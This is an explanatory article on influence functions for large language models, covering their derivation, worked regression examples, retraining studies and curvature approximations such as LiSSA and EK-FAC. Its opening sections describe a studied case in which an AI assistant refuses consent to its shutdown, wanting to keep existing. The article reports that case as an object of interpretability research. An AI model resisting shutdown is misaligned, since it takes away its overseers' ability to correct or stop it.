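# Influence Functions for Large Language Models: Method, Accuracy and Use Across Training Stages

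## What question influence functions answer about a language model

Influence functions are statistical methods that estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples had slightly more or less weight. For a large language model, they estimate which training texts made a given output more or less likely. They are one branch of training data attribution, which includes any method that traces a model's behaviour to the training examples responsible for it.

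*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applies the method to a short conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The user says that an experiment is over and that the assistant now has to be shut down, but that its consent is needed first. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and would "prefer to continue existing and learning".

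The model may have produced this answer by copying or splicing together passages in which a character pleads for its life. It may have learned something more general about how machines in stories behave, or it may even be reasoning from a detailed picture of its own situation. The wording of the answer fits all three explanations, so Grosse and colleagues looked at which training texts made the answer likely. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), near-identical passages at the top of the ranked training texts would suggest splicing, while texts that share only a theme would suggest that the model has acquired more abstract concepts.

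### The counterfactual

Influence functions give "responsible" a counterfactual meaning. The question is how much the probability of the refusal would change if someone added another copy of a certain story to the training set, or removed the story, and then retrained the model. The story supported the refusal if removing it lowers that probability, and worked against the refusal if removing it raises the probability.

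The direct way to find out is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without the example and measuring the difference. This is impractical for a language model. The open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) was trained on 7.1 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. If every sequence was full, that is roughly 1.7 billion examples, each of which would need its own pretraining run to test. Grosse and colleagues put the cost of a single run in the millions of dollars for 2023 models.

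Besides being expensive, leave-one-out retraining gives results that are highly sensitive to the randomness of training and can miss effects that examples have only as a group, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence*. If a thousand websites carry the same story, deleting one copy may barely change the model, even though deleting all of them would change it a lot.

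An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if a copy of one training example were added or removed. It calculates how the existing model would shift under a tiny change in the example's weight in the training loss, then scales that shift linearly to a whole copy. Because the scaling is linear, adding a copy and removing one have equal and opposite estimated effects.

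One might also care about changes other than adding or removing examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting influential examples, giving them more weight, and rewriting the responses they contain. It also cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of interventions on language models. Influence functions therefore aim to estimate the counterfactual, but how closely they do so has to be tested by experiment.

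### Parameters, queries and measurements

A language model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted its training text. For ordinary text, the loss on a sequence is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A token adds almost nothing to this sum if its probability was close to 1, and much more if its probability was low.

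The gradient is the vector of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Each slope shows whether the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Roughly, the story has a positive influence on the refusal if the step that lowers the loss on the story also raises the probability of the refusal. The full calculation must also account for how much that step would raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

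A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), for example, uses 25 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-2 7B, an open model, and 12 from the next stage. The first stage ended at 3,896 billion tokens. An influence estimate applies to the checkpoint used to compute it, and the same story may score differently at another checkpoint.

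The query is the behaviour to explain, written as a prompt and a completion. The measurement is the number whose change the method estimates, usually the log-probability of the completion given the prompt. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", Grosse and colleagues measure only the log-probability of the name, given the words before it. An influence of 1 on their scale means that adding one copy of the training text would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7.

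Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), an early application to language tasks, a positive score means that removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Other work measures how giving an example more weight changes the loss, so an example that supports the prediction gets a negative score.

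### What counts as a training example at each stage

Developers train an assistant in stages, and the unit that one could add or remove changes along the way.

Pretraining is the first training stage and uses by far the most text. The model learns to predict the next token of a huge general corpus. Each training example is a sequence of fixed maximum length, so a novel is split into many examples. Grosse and colleagues scored sequences of 512 tokens, perhaps a page of print.

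Mid-training is a late phase of pretraining on selected material. Instella-MoE's mid-training used about 100 billion tokens, roughly 1.4% as many as the first phase, weighted towards science, mathematics and reasoning. The training examples are still token sequences. The resulting model is the base model, which can continue many kinds of text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with responses to imitate. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, describes SFT as next-token prediction on such pairs. At this stage, a training example is one prompt with its response.

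Preference training uses comparisons between responses. The most common form in the open recipes discussed here is direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which each example contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Removing an example removes the whole comparison, including its effect on both responses.

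Reinforcement learning (RL) is the awkward case because the dataset contains prompts but no responses to imitate. The model samples its own responses, known as rollouts, and a reward determines which of them training reinforces. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a program sets the reward for mathematical answers by comparing them with the known solution, and code receives a reward only if it passes every test. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a run with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 4,096 rollouts for each parameter update. The run used only prompts on which some rollouts succeeded and others failed.

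In RL, the training example could be either the prompt or the rollout. One can delete a prompt from the dataset in advance, but a rollout exists only because a particular checkpoint produced it. Removing an early prompt changes later checkpoints, and so changes the rollouts they produce for every other prompt. The plain counterfactual requires a fixed list of examples from which to remove one, and RL has no such list of responses.

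Recipes also differ in the number and order of stages. *Rufus-Air* (2026) starts from a public base model and adds eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. Apertus 1.5 starts RL from post-SFT checkpoints, while Instella-MoE runs DPO between SFT and RL. In every case the effects accumulate, so a pretraining text helps set the starting point of every later stage.

### From regression to language models

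The mathematics of influence functions predates large language models. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studies the influence curve, which its abstract describes as "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". An estimator is a rule that computes a number from data, such as an average. The influence curve describes how far that number moves when a given value gets slightly more weight. More extreme values move an ordinary mean further, but a trimmed mean limits this effect by discarding the extremes.

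Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, proposed measuring a data point's influence by how far the fitted coefficients of a regression move when that point is dropped. He showed that, for n points, this takes a single fit on the full data rather than n + 1 regressions. The calculation uses each point's residual (how far it lies from the fitted value) and the weight its position gives it in the fit. Because influence depends on both, a point that fits badly can have little influence, and vice versa. In one of Cook's examples, which explains employment from 1947 to 1962 by six economic variables, 1956 had the largest standardised residual, yet dropping it barely changed the coefficients. Dropping 1951, which Cook noted was the first full year of the Korean War, changed them most.

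The shortcut is exact for least-squares regression. Cook (1986) later doubted that Hampel's influence curve was the right basis for such diagnostics, because it depends on the data's true distribution. The diagnostics nevertheless entered machine learning through the derivative that defines this curve, since exact deletion formulas are not available there.

Work on explaining predictions had mostly taken the trained model as given. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) asked "where the model came from" and used the derivative to estimate the effect of removing a training point. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates for the 500 most influential images closely matched the results of actual retraining. The theory assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it. Neither assumption holds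 for a typical deep network, though Koh and Liang argued that the estimates remained useful there. The computation required limited the method to small models for several years. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest model studied with influence functions before 2023 was an image model with 300 million parameters, while they studied language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Similarity, storage and influence

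A search for training texts that resemble the refusal would take far less computation than estimating influence, but it would miss some of what influence measures. In Koh and Liang's digit classifier, a training image of a 7 could make the model less confident that another image showed a 7, because the model treated the two images as very different. A nearest-neighbour search cannot find that kind of harm. It also ignores that examples the model already predicts well have little effect on training, and that the remaining data resist some changes to the model more than others.

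Grosse and colleagues measured how much a training sequence of English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations influenced an English-to-Mandarin query. The influence was 0.116, but it fell to 0.030 when the same sentences appeared with the Mandarin first. A search that counts shared words would rate the two versions equally.

Sindlinger and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Chang and colleagues, a plain word-matching search was better than an influence method at finding texts that state a queried fact. The method may have estimated influence poorly, or the texts that state a fact may often not be the ones that most raise the probability the model gives it. We can't tell which from the ranking alone.

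Measuring influence is also different from locating knowledge inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer a model's internal computations, looks for the components that produce an output in one fixed set of parameters. Influence compares the present parameters with those that slightly different training data would have produced. Grosse and colleagues connect the two approaches by dividing an influence score among the network's layers and treating the result as a clue to where knowledge is stored, though the score still measures the influence of a training text.

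### Repertoire and choice

In the shutdown example, a fine-tuned assistant gave the refusal, but Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant. They state that their results concern why a response was in the model's initial repertoire when fine-tuning began, and do not explain why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

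A base model could continue the shutdown prompt by refusing, agreeing, making a joke or changing the subject, and pretraining gives each of these some probability. SFT, preference training and RL then raise some of these probabilities and lower others. Suppose a science-fiction novel ranks as the most influential document for the refusal in the base model, but a few hundred fine-tuning examples written in a warm first-person voice led the assistant to refuse. Someone who wanted to change the assistant's answer would mostly need to know about the fine-tuning examples.

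Studying choice requires using the finished assistant's checkpoint and including the later stages' data among the candidates. The measurement probably has to change too, because a text can raise the probability of the refusal by making all talk of shutdown more likely. Sindlinger and colleagues address a similar problem by subtracting a training text's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a minimally different correct one, so that whatever the two sentences share largely cancels. For the shutdown query, the natural contrast would be between refusing and consenting. In 2023 Anthropic left the extension to fine-tuning for later research.

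## The formula and what it estimates for a neural network

For a regression, the influence estimate has a short derivation and an exact meaning. Neural networks violate the assumptions behind that derivation, so the formula needs a different interpretation for them.

### Deriving the estimate

Write θ for the vector of all the model's parameters and L(z, θ) for the loss on a training example z. Training on N examples looks for the parameters that minimise the average loss:

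J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

Call those parameters θ̂. Now give one example z some extra weight ε and minimise again:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

This response function maps each weight ε to the parameters at which training would end. Setting ε = 0 gives θ̂, ε = 1/N adds a copy of z, and ε = −1/N removes one.

At a minimum the loss has zero slope in every direction. Writing ∇ for the gradient, this means that for every ε

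∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

The equation defines θ(ε) only implicitly, since there is usually no way to solve it for θ. The implicit function theorem helps here. Let H be the Hessian of J at θ̂, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the slopes change as the parameters move. If H is invertible, the theorem guarantees that exactly one smooth curve of solutions passes through θ̂ near ε = 0. One can then differentiate the equation with respect to ε:

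(∇²J + ε ∇²L(z)) dθ/dε + ∇L(z) = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket vanishes and ∇²J is H, which leaves

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Multiplying by ε gives the estimated parameter change, −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z). It is an estimate because it follows the tangent to the curve at ε = 0 rather than the curve itself.

A list of billions of parameter changes is not much use, so one chooses a measurement f, such as the log-probability of the query's completion. By the chain rule,

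df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where the raised T means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the products summed. Dividing by N gives the estimated effect of one added copy.

The rightmost factor, ∇L(z), is the example's pull on the parameters, which is weak if the model already predicts the example well. The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. It shrinks the pull in directions where a small move would sharply raise the training loss and magnifies it where the loss would barely change. ∇f then picks out the part of the resulting move that affects the measurement. When Koh and Liang left out the inverse Hessian, even the training images of a 7 that hurt their digit classifier's recognition of another 7 appeared to help.

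The formula has a minus sign because training lowers the loss, so −∇L(z) points in the direction that makes the training text more likely. If f is the log-probability of the completion, a training text that makes the completion more likely gets a positive score. Some papers, such as Rubinstein and Hopkins's *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), define influence as the effect of dropping an example, so their formulas have no minus sign.

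### A regression small enough to check

The model y = θx has a single parameter, θ. Fitting it by least squares to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), with loss L = ½(y − θx)² at each point, gives θ = Σxy/Σx² = 23/14, or about 1.643. The first two points lie on the line y = x, and the third raises the fitted slope above 1.

The gradient of the loss on (3, 6) is −x(y − θx) = −3 × (6 − 4.929) = −3.214. The Hessian is the average of x², which is 14/3 or 4.667. The formula gives dθ/dε = 3.214/4.667 = 0.689, so more weight on this point makes the line steeper. Removing the point means setting ε = −1/3, and the predicted change in θ is −0.230. Refitting to the other two points gives a slope of exactly 1, a change of −0.643. The predicted change has the right sign but is only about a third as large as the actual change.

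The estimate is much more accurate for (1, 1). The gradient is +0.643, and the predicted change on removal is +0.0459. Refitting without the point gives 22/13, an actual change of +0.0495.

| Point removed | Predicted change in θ | Actual change in θ | Leverage | Actual ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | +0.0459 | +0.0495 | 1/14 | 14/13 ≈ 1.08 |
| (2, 2) | +0.1837 | +0.2571 | 4/14 | 14/10 = 1.40 |
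| (3, 6) | −0.2296 | −0.6429 | 9/14 | 14/5 = 2.80 |

Leverage is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point's position lets it determine the fit. In this model it equals x²/Σx², the point's share of the total curvature. If e = y − θ̂x is the point's residual, removing the point changes θ̂ by exactly −xe/(Σx² − x²), while the formula gives −xe/Σx². The exact change is therefore 1/(1 − leverage) times the estimate.

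The missing factor comes from the term ε∇²L(z), which dropped out of the derivation at ε = 0. Removing a point removes both its gradient and its contribution to the curvature. Without (3, 6), the curvature falls from 14/3 to 5/3, so the parameter moves much further than the formula predicts.

When an example is added, the formula makes the opposite error and overestimates the effect. A second copy of (3, 6) would raise the slope by 0.140, but the formula predicts 0.230. The error can be larger for groups. Because the estimate is linear, the predicted effect of removing (2, 2) and (3, 6) together is the sum of their separate effects, −0.046. The actual change is −0.643, fourteen times as large. The predicted effects nearly cancel because removing (2, 2) raises the slope and removing (3, 6) lowers it, but together the two points supply 13/14 of the curvature.

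One can correct the error by replacing H with the Hessian of the remaining data. This gives a single Newton step, which is exact for least squares, but it requires a new inverse for every set of examples removed, while influence functions reuse one inverse for all of them. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proves how the errors of both methods grow in logistic regression with d normally distributed features and n points, when d is well below √n. When one random point is removed, the error is typically of order d/n² for the Newton step and d√d/n² for the influence estimate, ignoring logarithmic factors. The influence estimate therefore becomes less accurate relative to the Newton step as the number of parameters grows.

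*Rescaled Influence Functions* tests a correction that needs less computation, multiplying each influence estimate by 1/(1 − leverage). Rubinstein and Hopkins fitted logistic regressions to five datasets of images, emails and sounds and removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training points. Ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the effect of removal, while the rescaled ones closely matched it. The two methods agreed when there were many more points than parameters, or when a strong penalty on large parameters accounted for most of the curvature.

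These results are for convex models, but they suggest where to be careful with language models. A pretraining sequence will usually have little leverage because it is one of perhaps billions. A text that is one of the few on its subject, or an example in a fine-tuning set of a few hundred, may have more.

### Where a neural network breaks the derivation

A regression with as many parameters as points can pass through every point. Every residual is then zero, so the formula gives no change when a point is removed, but the remaining points no longer determine a unique fit. Large networks often have this problem and two others, and a toy model with one parameter can show all three.

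Suppose a model outputs θ² and has one training example with target 1, so that the loss is ½(θ² − 1)². The loss has two lowest points, θ = 1 and θ = −1, and which one training reaches depends on where it starts. The parameters that minimise the loss are therefore not unique, and the response function is not uniquely defined either. In a large network there may also be directions in which the parameters can move without changing the loss. The curvature along those directions is zero, so H has no inverse.

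Suppose training stops at θ = 0.5. People routinely stop before convergence because continuing costs money and can lead to overfitting. The slope at 0.5 is −0.75, but the derivation assumes a slope of zero. If training resumed, θ would rise whether or not anyone changed the weight of an example, so comparing the model before and after would mix the effect of further training with the effect of the weight change.

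The second derivative at θ = 0.5 is also negative, −0.5. The formula therefore gives dθ/dε = −(−0.75)/(−0.5) = −1.5, so by this estimate more weight on the example would push θ down and make the prediction worse, but any training step on the example would push θ up.

Koh and Liang addressed this with damping, which adds a small positive constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian and so replaces H with H + λI (I is the identity matrix). In a direction with curvature c, the formula then divides the gradient by c + λ instead of c. With λ = 0.01, the result barely changes in a direction of curvature 2. In a direction of curvature 0.001, the gradient is multiplied by about 91 instead of 1,000, and in a completely flat direction the result is finite. Damping makes negative curvature positive in every direction only if λ is larger than the size of the most negative value, which is 0.5 in the toy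 model. That much damping could hide real differences in curvature elsewhere.

The usual alternative is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, G. A network's loss depends on its parameters in two stages: the parameters determine the outputs, and the outputs determine the loss. For a language model the outputs are logits, the scores that it converts into token probabilities. The full Hessian includes the curvature of both stages. The Gauss-Newton Hessian treats the first stage as a straight line and keeps only the curvature of the second:

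G = average over the training data of Jᵢᵀ Hᵢ Jᵢ

Here Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters (J without a subscript is the average loss), and Hᵢ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs. The standard language-modelling loss is convex in the logits, so G never has a negative eigenvalue, and G + λI is invertible for any positive λ. In the toy model, the derivative of the output θ² at θ = 0.5 is 1 and the squared-error loss has curvature 1, so G = 1. Without damping, the formula now gives dθ/dε = 0.75, which has the correct sign.

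Damping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian make the calculation possible, but using them does not show what the result means. For some years, the main evidence about its meaning came from retraining small networks.

### Retraining small networks

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on networks of increasing size. They started with a tiny network trained on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements, because they could invert its exact Hessian and so rule out errors from approximating the inverse. After training for 60,000 steps, they removed one training point at a time, continued for 7,500 steps from the trained parameters, and compared the actual changes in loss on one badly predicted test flower with the estimated changes. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists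 have the same order and around 0 when their orders are unrelated.

With weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, the rank correlation was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular and required damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation and increased the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

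They then tested image classifiers, using MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each network they chose the test image with the highest loss, took the 40 training images with the highest estimated influence on it, and retrained without each of them in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for five of the six networks, ordered from the smallest to the deepest.

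| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The decline with depth is fairly consistent when weight decay is on. Weight decay helps less consistently, since two of the larger networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Each entry is based on one test image and 40 training images, so I would not rely much on any single number.

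Agreement also depended on the choice of examples. It was usually lower for test images with a mid-range loss. For the small convolutional network, estimates were good for the most influential training images but much worse for those at the 30th percentile of influence. A method can therefore be useful for finding the most influential examples even when it ranks the rest badly.

On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues tried. Retraining was part of the problem. Two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing any images lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679 and raised it on the other by 0.066. Changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million.

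A poor match between influence estimates and retraining could also come from the retraining, although the paper's title suggests that influence functions were at fault. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) still considered the reason for the fragility unclear in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, where they re-examined the metrics and procedures used to validate the estimates.

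### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into parts and measured each. They constructed a series of retraining procedures that lead from ordinary leave-one-out retraining to the influence formula, changing one thing at a time:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original random parameters and continuing from the trained ones. The formula describes a small move away from the trained model, so it is closer to the latter.
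- The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to the curvature is equivalent to adding a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, which ordinary retraining lacks.
- The non-convergence gap is the effect of simply training for longer. Retraining a model that had stopped early also improves its fit to all the other examples.
- Linearisation error comes from following the tangent to the response curve, as in the regression above.
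- Solver error comes from computing the inverse only approximately.

For each network they deleted one random training example, repeated this 20 times, and measured how much the network's outputs on the training data differed between neighbouring procedures. Networks vary in the number and scale of their outputs, so these differences can be compared only within a row of the table.

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
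|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, FashionMNIST | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.74 | 14.33 | 11.41 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two-layer transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.93 | 30.76 | 61.68 | 5.00 | 3.32 |

The first three columns account for nearly all of the disagreement. Bae and colleagues call them gaps rather than errors because each comes from asking a different question about the effect of the data, whereas linearisation and the solver introduce mistakes in answering a given question. They found the two errors to be at least ten times smaller than the gaps for most networks. The transformer, the only language model in the table, is a partial exception, with a linearisation error about a sixth the size of its proximity gap.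 In the other models, that error is negligible.

The warm-start result is in some tension with Basu and colleagues' own check, in which continuing from the trained parameters gave much the same answer as starting again. Bae and colleagues note that earlier analyses used strong regularisation or trained to convergence, both of which shrink the gaps. In their own experiments, more weight decay reduced every component, and longer training reduced the non-convergence gap. More damping reduced the two errors but widened the proximity gap. Removing more of the training set sharply increased the linearisation error.

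They also checked how much of the mismatch came from longer training. They continued training once with the full data and once with an example removed, then took the difference between the two results, which largely cancelled the effect of the extra training. For the MNIST network, influence estimates had a correlation of 0.73 with this difference, compared with 0.21 for ordinary retraining from the trained parameters. On Energy, a small regression dataset, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.44.

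### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues went on to define the quantity that the formula does estimate, which they called the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the parameters at which training stopped, converged or not, and let yᵢ(θ) be the network's outputs on training example i. For a given extra weight ε, the PBRF is the θ that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θₛ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖².

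The first term replaces the training loss. D is a Bregman divergence:

D(y, yₛ) = Lᵢ(y) − Lᵢ(yₛ) − ∇Lᵢ(yₛ)ᵀ (y − yₛ)

D measures how far the loss at the new outputs y lies above the tangent drawn at the old outputs yₛ. A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so D is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs have not changed. For squared error, D is ½(y − yₛ)², which does not depend on the original target. For a language model, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new token probabilities, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The term therefore penalizes changes to the network's present predictions, including the wrong ones, and does not reward further learning from the rest of the data.

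The second term is the extra weight on example z, unchanged from the classical derivation. A positive ε favours parameters that lower the loss on z, and a negative ε favours parameters that raise it. The third term is a form of damping that penalises the squared distance between the new parameters and the trained ones. For simple quadratic losses, stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, so Bae and colleagues suggest thinking of the penalty as a limited number of training steps starting from the trained model.

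With ε = 0 only the first and third terms remain. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes in its version of the derivation, neither can be negative and both are zero at θₛ. The trained parameters are therefore an exact minimum of this objective, even though they may not minimise the training loss. With that restored, the implicit function theorem applies again and gives

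dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ).

At the trained outputs, the Hessian of the Bregman divergence equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian G. G leaves out the part of the full Hessian that multiplies the curvature of the network's outputs by the slope of the loss with respect to those outputs, and this part is zero because the Bregman divergence has zero slope there. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight data for steering a model's internal activations, therefore treats the damped Gauss-Newton formula as the exact influence on a different object rather than as an approximation. The formula is exact only for the rate of change at ε = 0, so using it to estimate the effect of adding or removing a whole example still introduces linearisation error.

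For a measurement f, the estimate becomes

df/dε = −∇f(θₛ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₛ).

Grosse and colleagues used this form for language models. For a model with billions of parameters, the inverse has to be approximated, as the next section explains. The choice of λ determines how far the hypothetical model may move. When λ is very large, it dominates G, and the ranking of training examples becomes the same as one that ignores curvature and uses only the dot product of the two gradients.

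In Bae and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, the formula matched the PBRF far better than it matched retraining. They removed random training examples and compared the resulting changes in test loss with the influence estimates. For the two-hidden-layer network, the rank correlation was 0.01 for retraining from scratch, 0.35 for continuing from the trained parameters, and 0.99 for the PBRF. For ResNet-20, the figures were −0.06, 0.09 and 0.76. The match with the PBRF was weakest for LeNet, at 0.52. Because the removed examples were random, most of them probably had little effect, which may partly explain why the correlations with retraining were lower than many of Basu and colleagues' figures for the most influential images.

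### What the local answer leaves out

The PBRF describes how a trained model would change if one example's loss were given slightly more weight while the model's other predictions and its parameters stayed close to their current values. The original counterfactual was instead the model that would have resulted if it had been trained without the example.

An influence estimate can differ from an example's actual effect on training. In the toy model, an example that pushed θ across zero early in training would decide whether the model ended at 1 or at −1. Once the model has settled near 1, the penalty on distance and the tangent approximation both keep the estimate near 1, so it does not reflect the example's decisive role. Something similar could happen in a language model if certain texts caused it to develop a general mechanism early in training. By the end, the model may predict those texts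 so well that their gradients are close to zero, and they would then get low scores for behaviour that depends on the mechanism.

Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss phenomena of this kind, such as the formation of complex circuits (groups of components that jointly carry out a computation) and global rearrangements of a model's internal representations. They tested their estimates against the PBRF but left open how well the PBRF captures the parts of training that people want to understand.

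Bae and colleagues argue that most uses of influence functions do not need exact retraining effects. They gave random labels to 10% of the images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked all the images by the PBRF effect of removing each one on the loss for that same image. The top 20% of the list contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions also did much better than random inspection. I find the argument convincing for that task, because a mislabelled image that the finished model fits with difficulty can be detected from that model. It is less convincing for the shutdown refusal, where the aim is to learn how the behaviour arose. Claims about origins need support from retraining experiments on language models, and a close match to the PBRF cannot replace those experiments.

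## Approximating the curvature of a model with billions of parameters

The influence formula contains the inverse of the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, (G + λI)⁻¹. If a model has D parameters, G has D² entries. The smallest language model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 810 million parameters, so its G would have about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries and fill 2.6 million terabytes at four bytes per entry. For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, G would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Standard methods for inverting a matrix also take time proportional to D³.

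The formula requires only the product of the inverse and a gradient, called the inverse-Hessian-vector product, rather than the whole inverse. The standard choice is to evaluate ∇fᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L starting from the query gradient, because this takes one such product per query, followed by a fast dot product with each training gradient. Starting from the training gradient would take a new inverse-Hessian-vector product for every training example. The remaining problem is how to compute the one product for each query.

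### LiSSA

Koh and Liang used an iterative method called LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm). It relies on two facts. Software can compute G times a vector without ever writing out G, for little more than the cost of a gradient. And one can build an inverse out of repeated multiplication, as in the geometric series for a number a between 0 and 2:

1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + (1 − a)³ + …

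LiSSA applies the same series to a matrix. To compute (G + λI)⁻¹v for a gradient v, it starts with r₀ = v and repeats

rⱼ = v + (I − α(G̃ + λI)) rⱼ₋₁.

Here G̃ is an estimate of G from a small random batch of training data, and α is a constant small enough to stop the recursion from diverging. After enough steps, αrⱼ is close to the answer.

LiSSA can need thousands of steps to converge. Suppose that a model has two directions, with curvatures 10 and 0.01, and that there is no damping. The correct multipliers are 1/10 = 0.1 and 1/0.01 = 100. The steep direction limits α to 0.1, and with that value LiSSA's multiplier for the steep direction is correct from the first step. In the flat direction, the multiplier is only about 10 after 100 steps, 63 after 1,000 and 95 after 3,000. Real networks have a similarly wide spread of curvatures. LiSSA also has to repeat the whole recursion for each new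 query.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping early, after J steps, has roughly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. In the example, stopping after 1,000 steps adds 0.01, which is as large as the flat direction's own curvature. The constant α is also hard to choose. In their experiments, the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1 across four small datasets, and the quality of the influence estimates was very sensitive to it. They note that LiSSA did worse than ignoring curvature altogether in some public comparisons, although in principle it is the more exact method.

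### K-FAC and EK-FAC

The alternative is to fit a compact approximation to G once and reuse it for every query. Martens and Grosse proposed one such approximation, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC), in 2015 to speed up training. It uses the structure of each layer.

Take a layer that multiplies M inputs by a weight matrix to produce P outputs. Let a be the vector of inputs, or activations, and let d be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the outputs. The gradient for the weight that connects input j to output i is just aⱼdᵢ. The gradient for the whole layer is therefore the Kronecker product a ⊗ d, which lists every entry of a multiplied by every entry of d. For language models of the usual kind, G equals the average of gradient times gradient-transposed when the gradients come from tokens that the model itself has sampled. For one layer and one token, this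 gives

G_layer = E[aaᵀ ⊗ ddᵀ] ≈ E[aaᵀ] ⊗ E[ddᵀ] = A ⊗ S,

where E means the average over the data. A is an M × M matrix and S is a P × P matrix. With 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the layer has 67 million weights and G_layer has 4.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, but A and S together have only 285 million. The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹, so it is enough to invert the two small matrices.

K-FAC gets each direction's curvature by multiplying an eigenvalue of A by an eigenvalue of S. Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC), from 2018, keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one. Grosse and colleagues carry it out as follows:

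1. Run training text through the model. At each position, sample a next token from the model's own predictions and backpropagate from the sampled token. The results are called pseudo-gradients, because they do not come from the real next tokens. Using the real ones would give a different matrix, the empirical Fisher, which is a worse stand-in for G.
2. For each layer, average aaᵀ and ddᵀ over the data to get A and S.
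3. Compute the eigenvectors of both matrices and put them in the columns of Q_A and Q_S. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from each matrix, defines a direction in the layer's weights.
4. Project fresh pseudo-gradients onto these directions and average the squares. This gives a P × M table Λ with one measured curvature per direction.
5. Choose a damping constant λ for the layer and add it to every entry of Λ.
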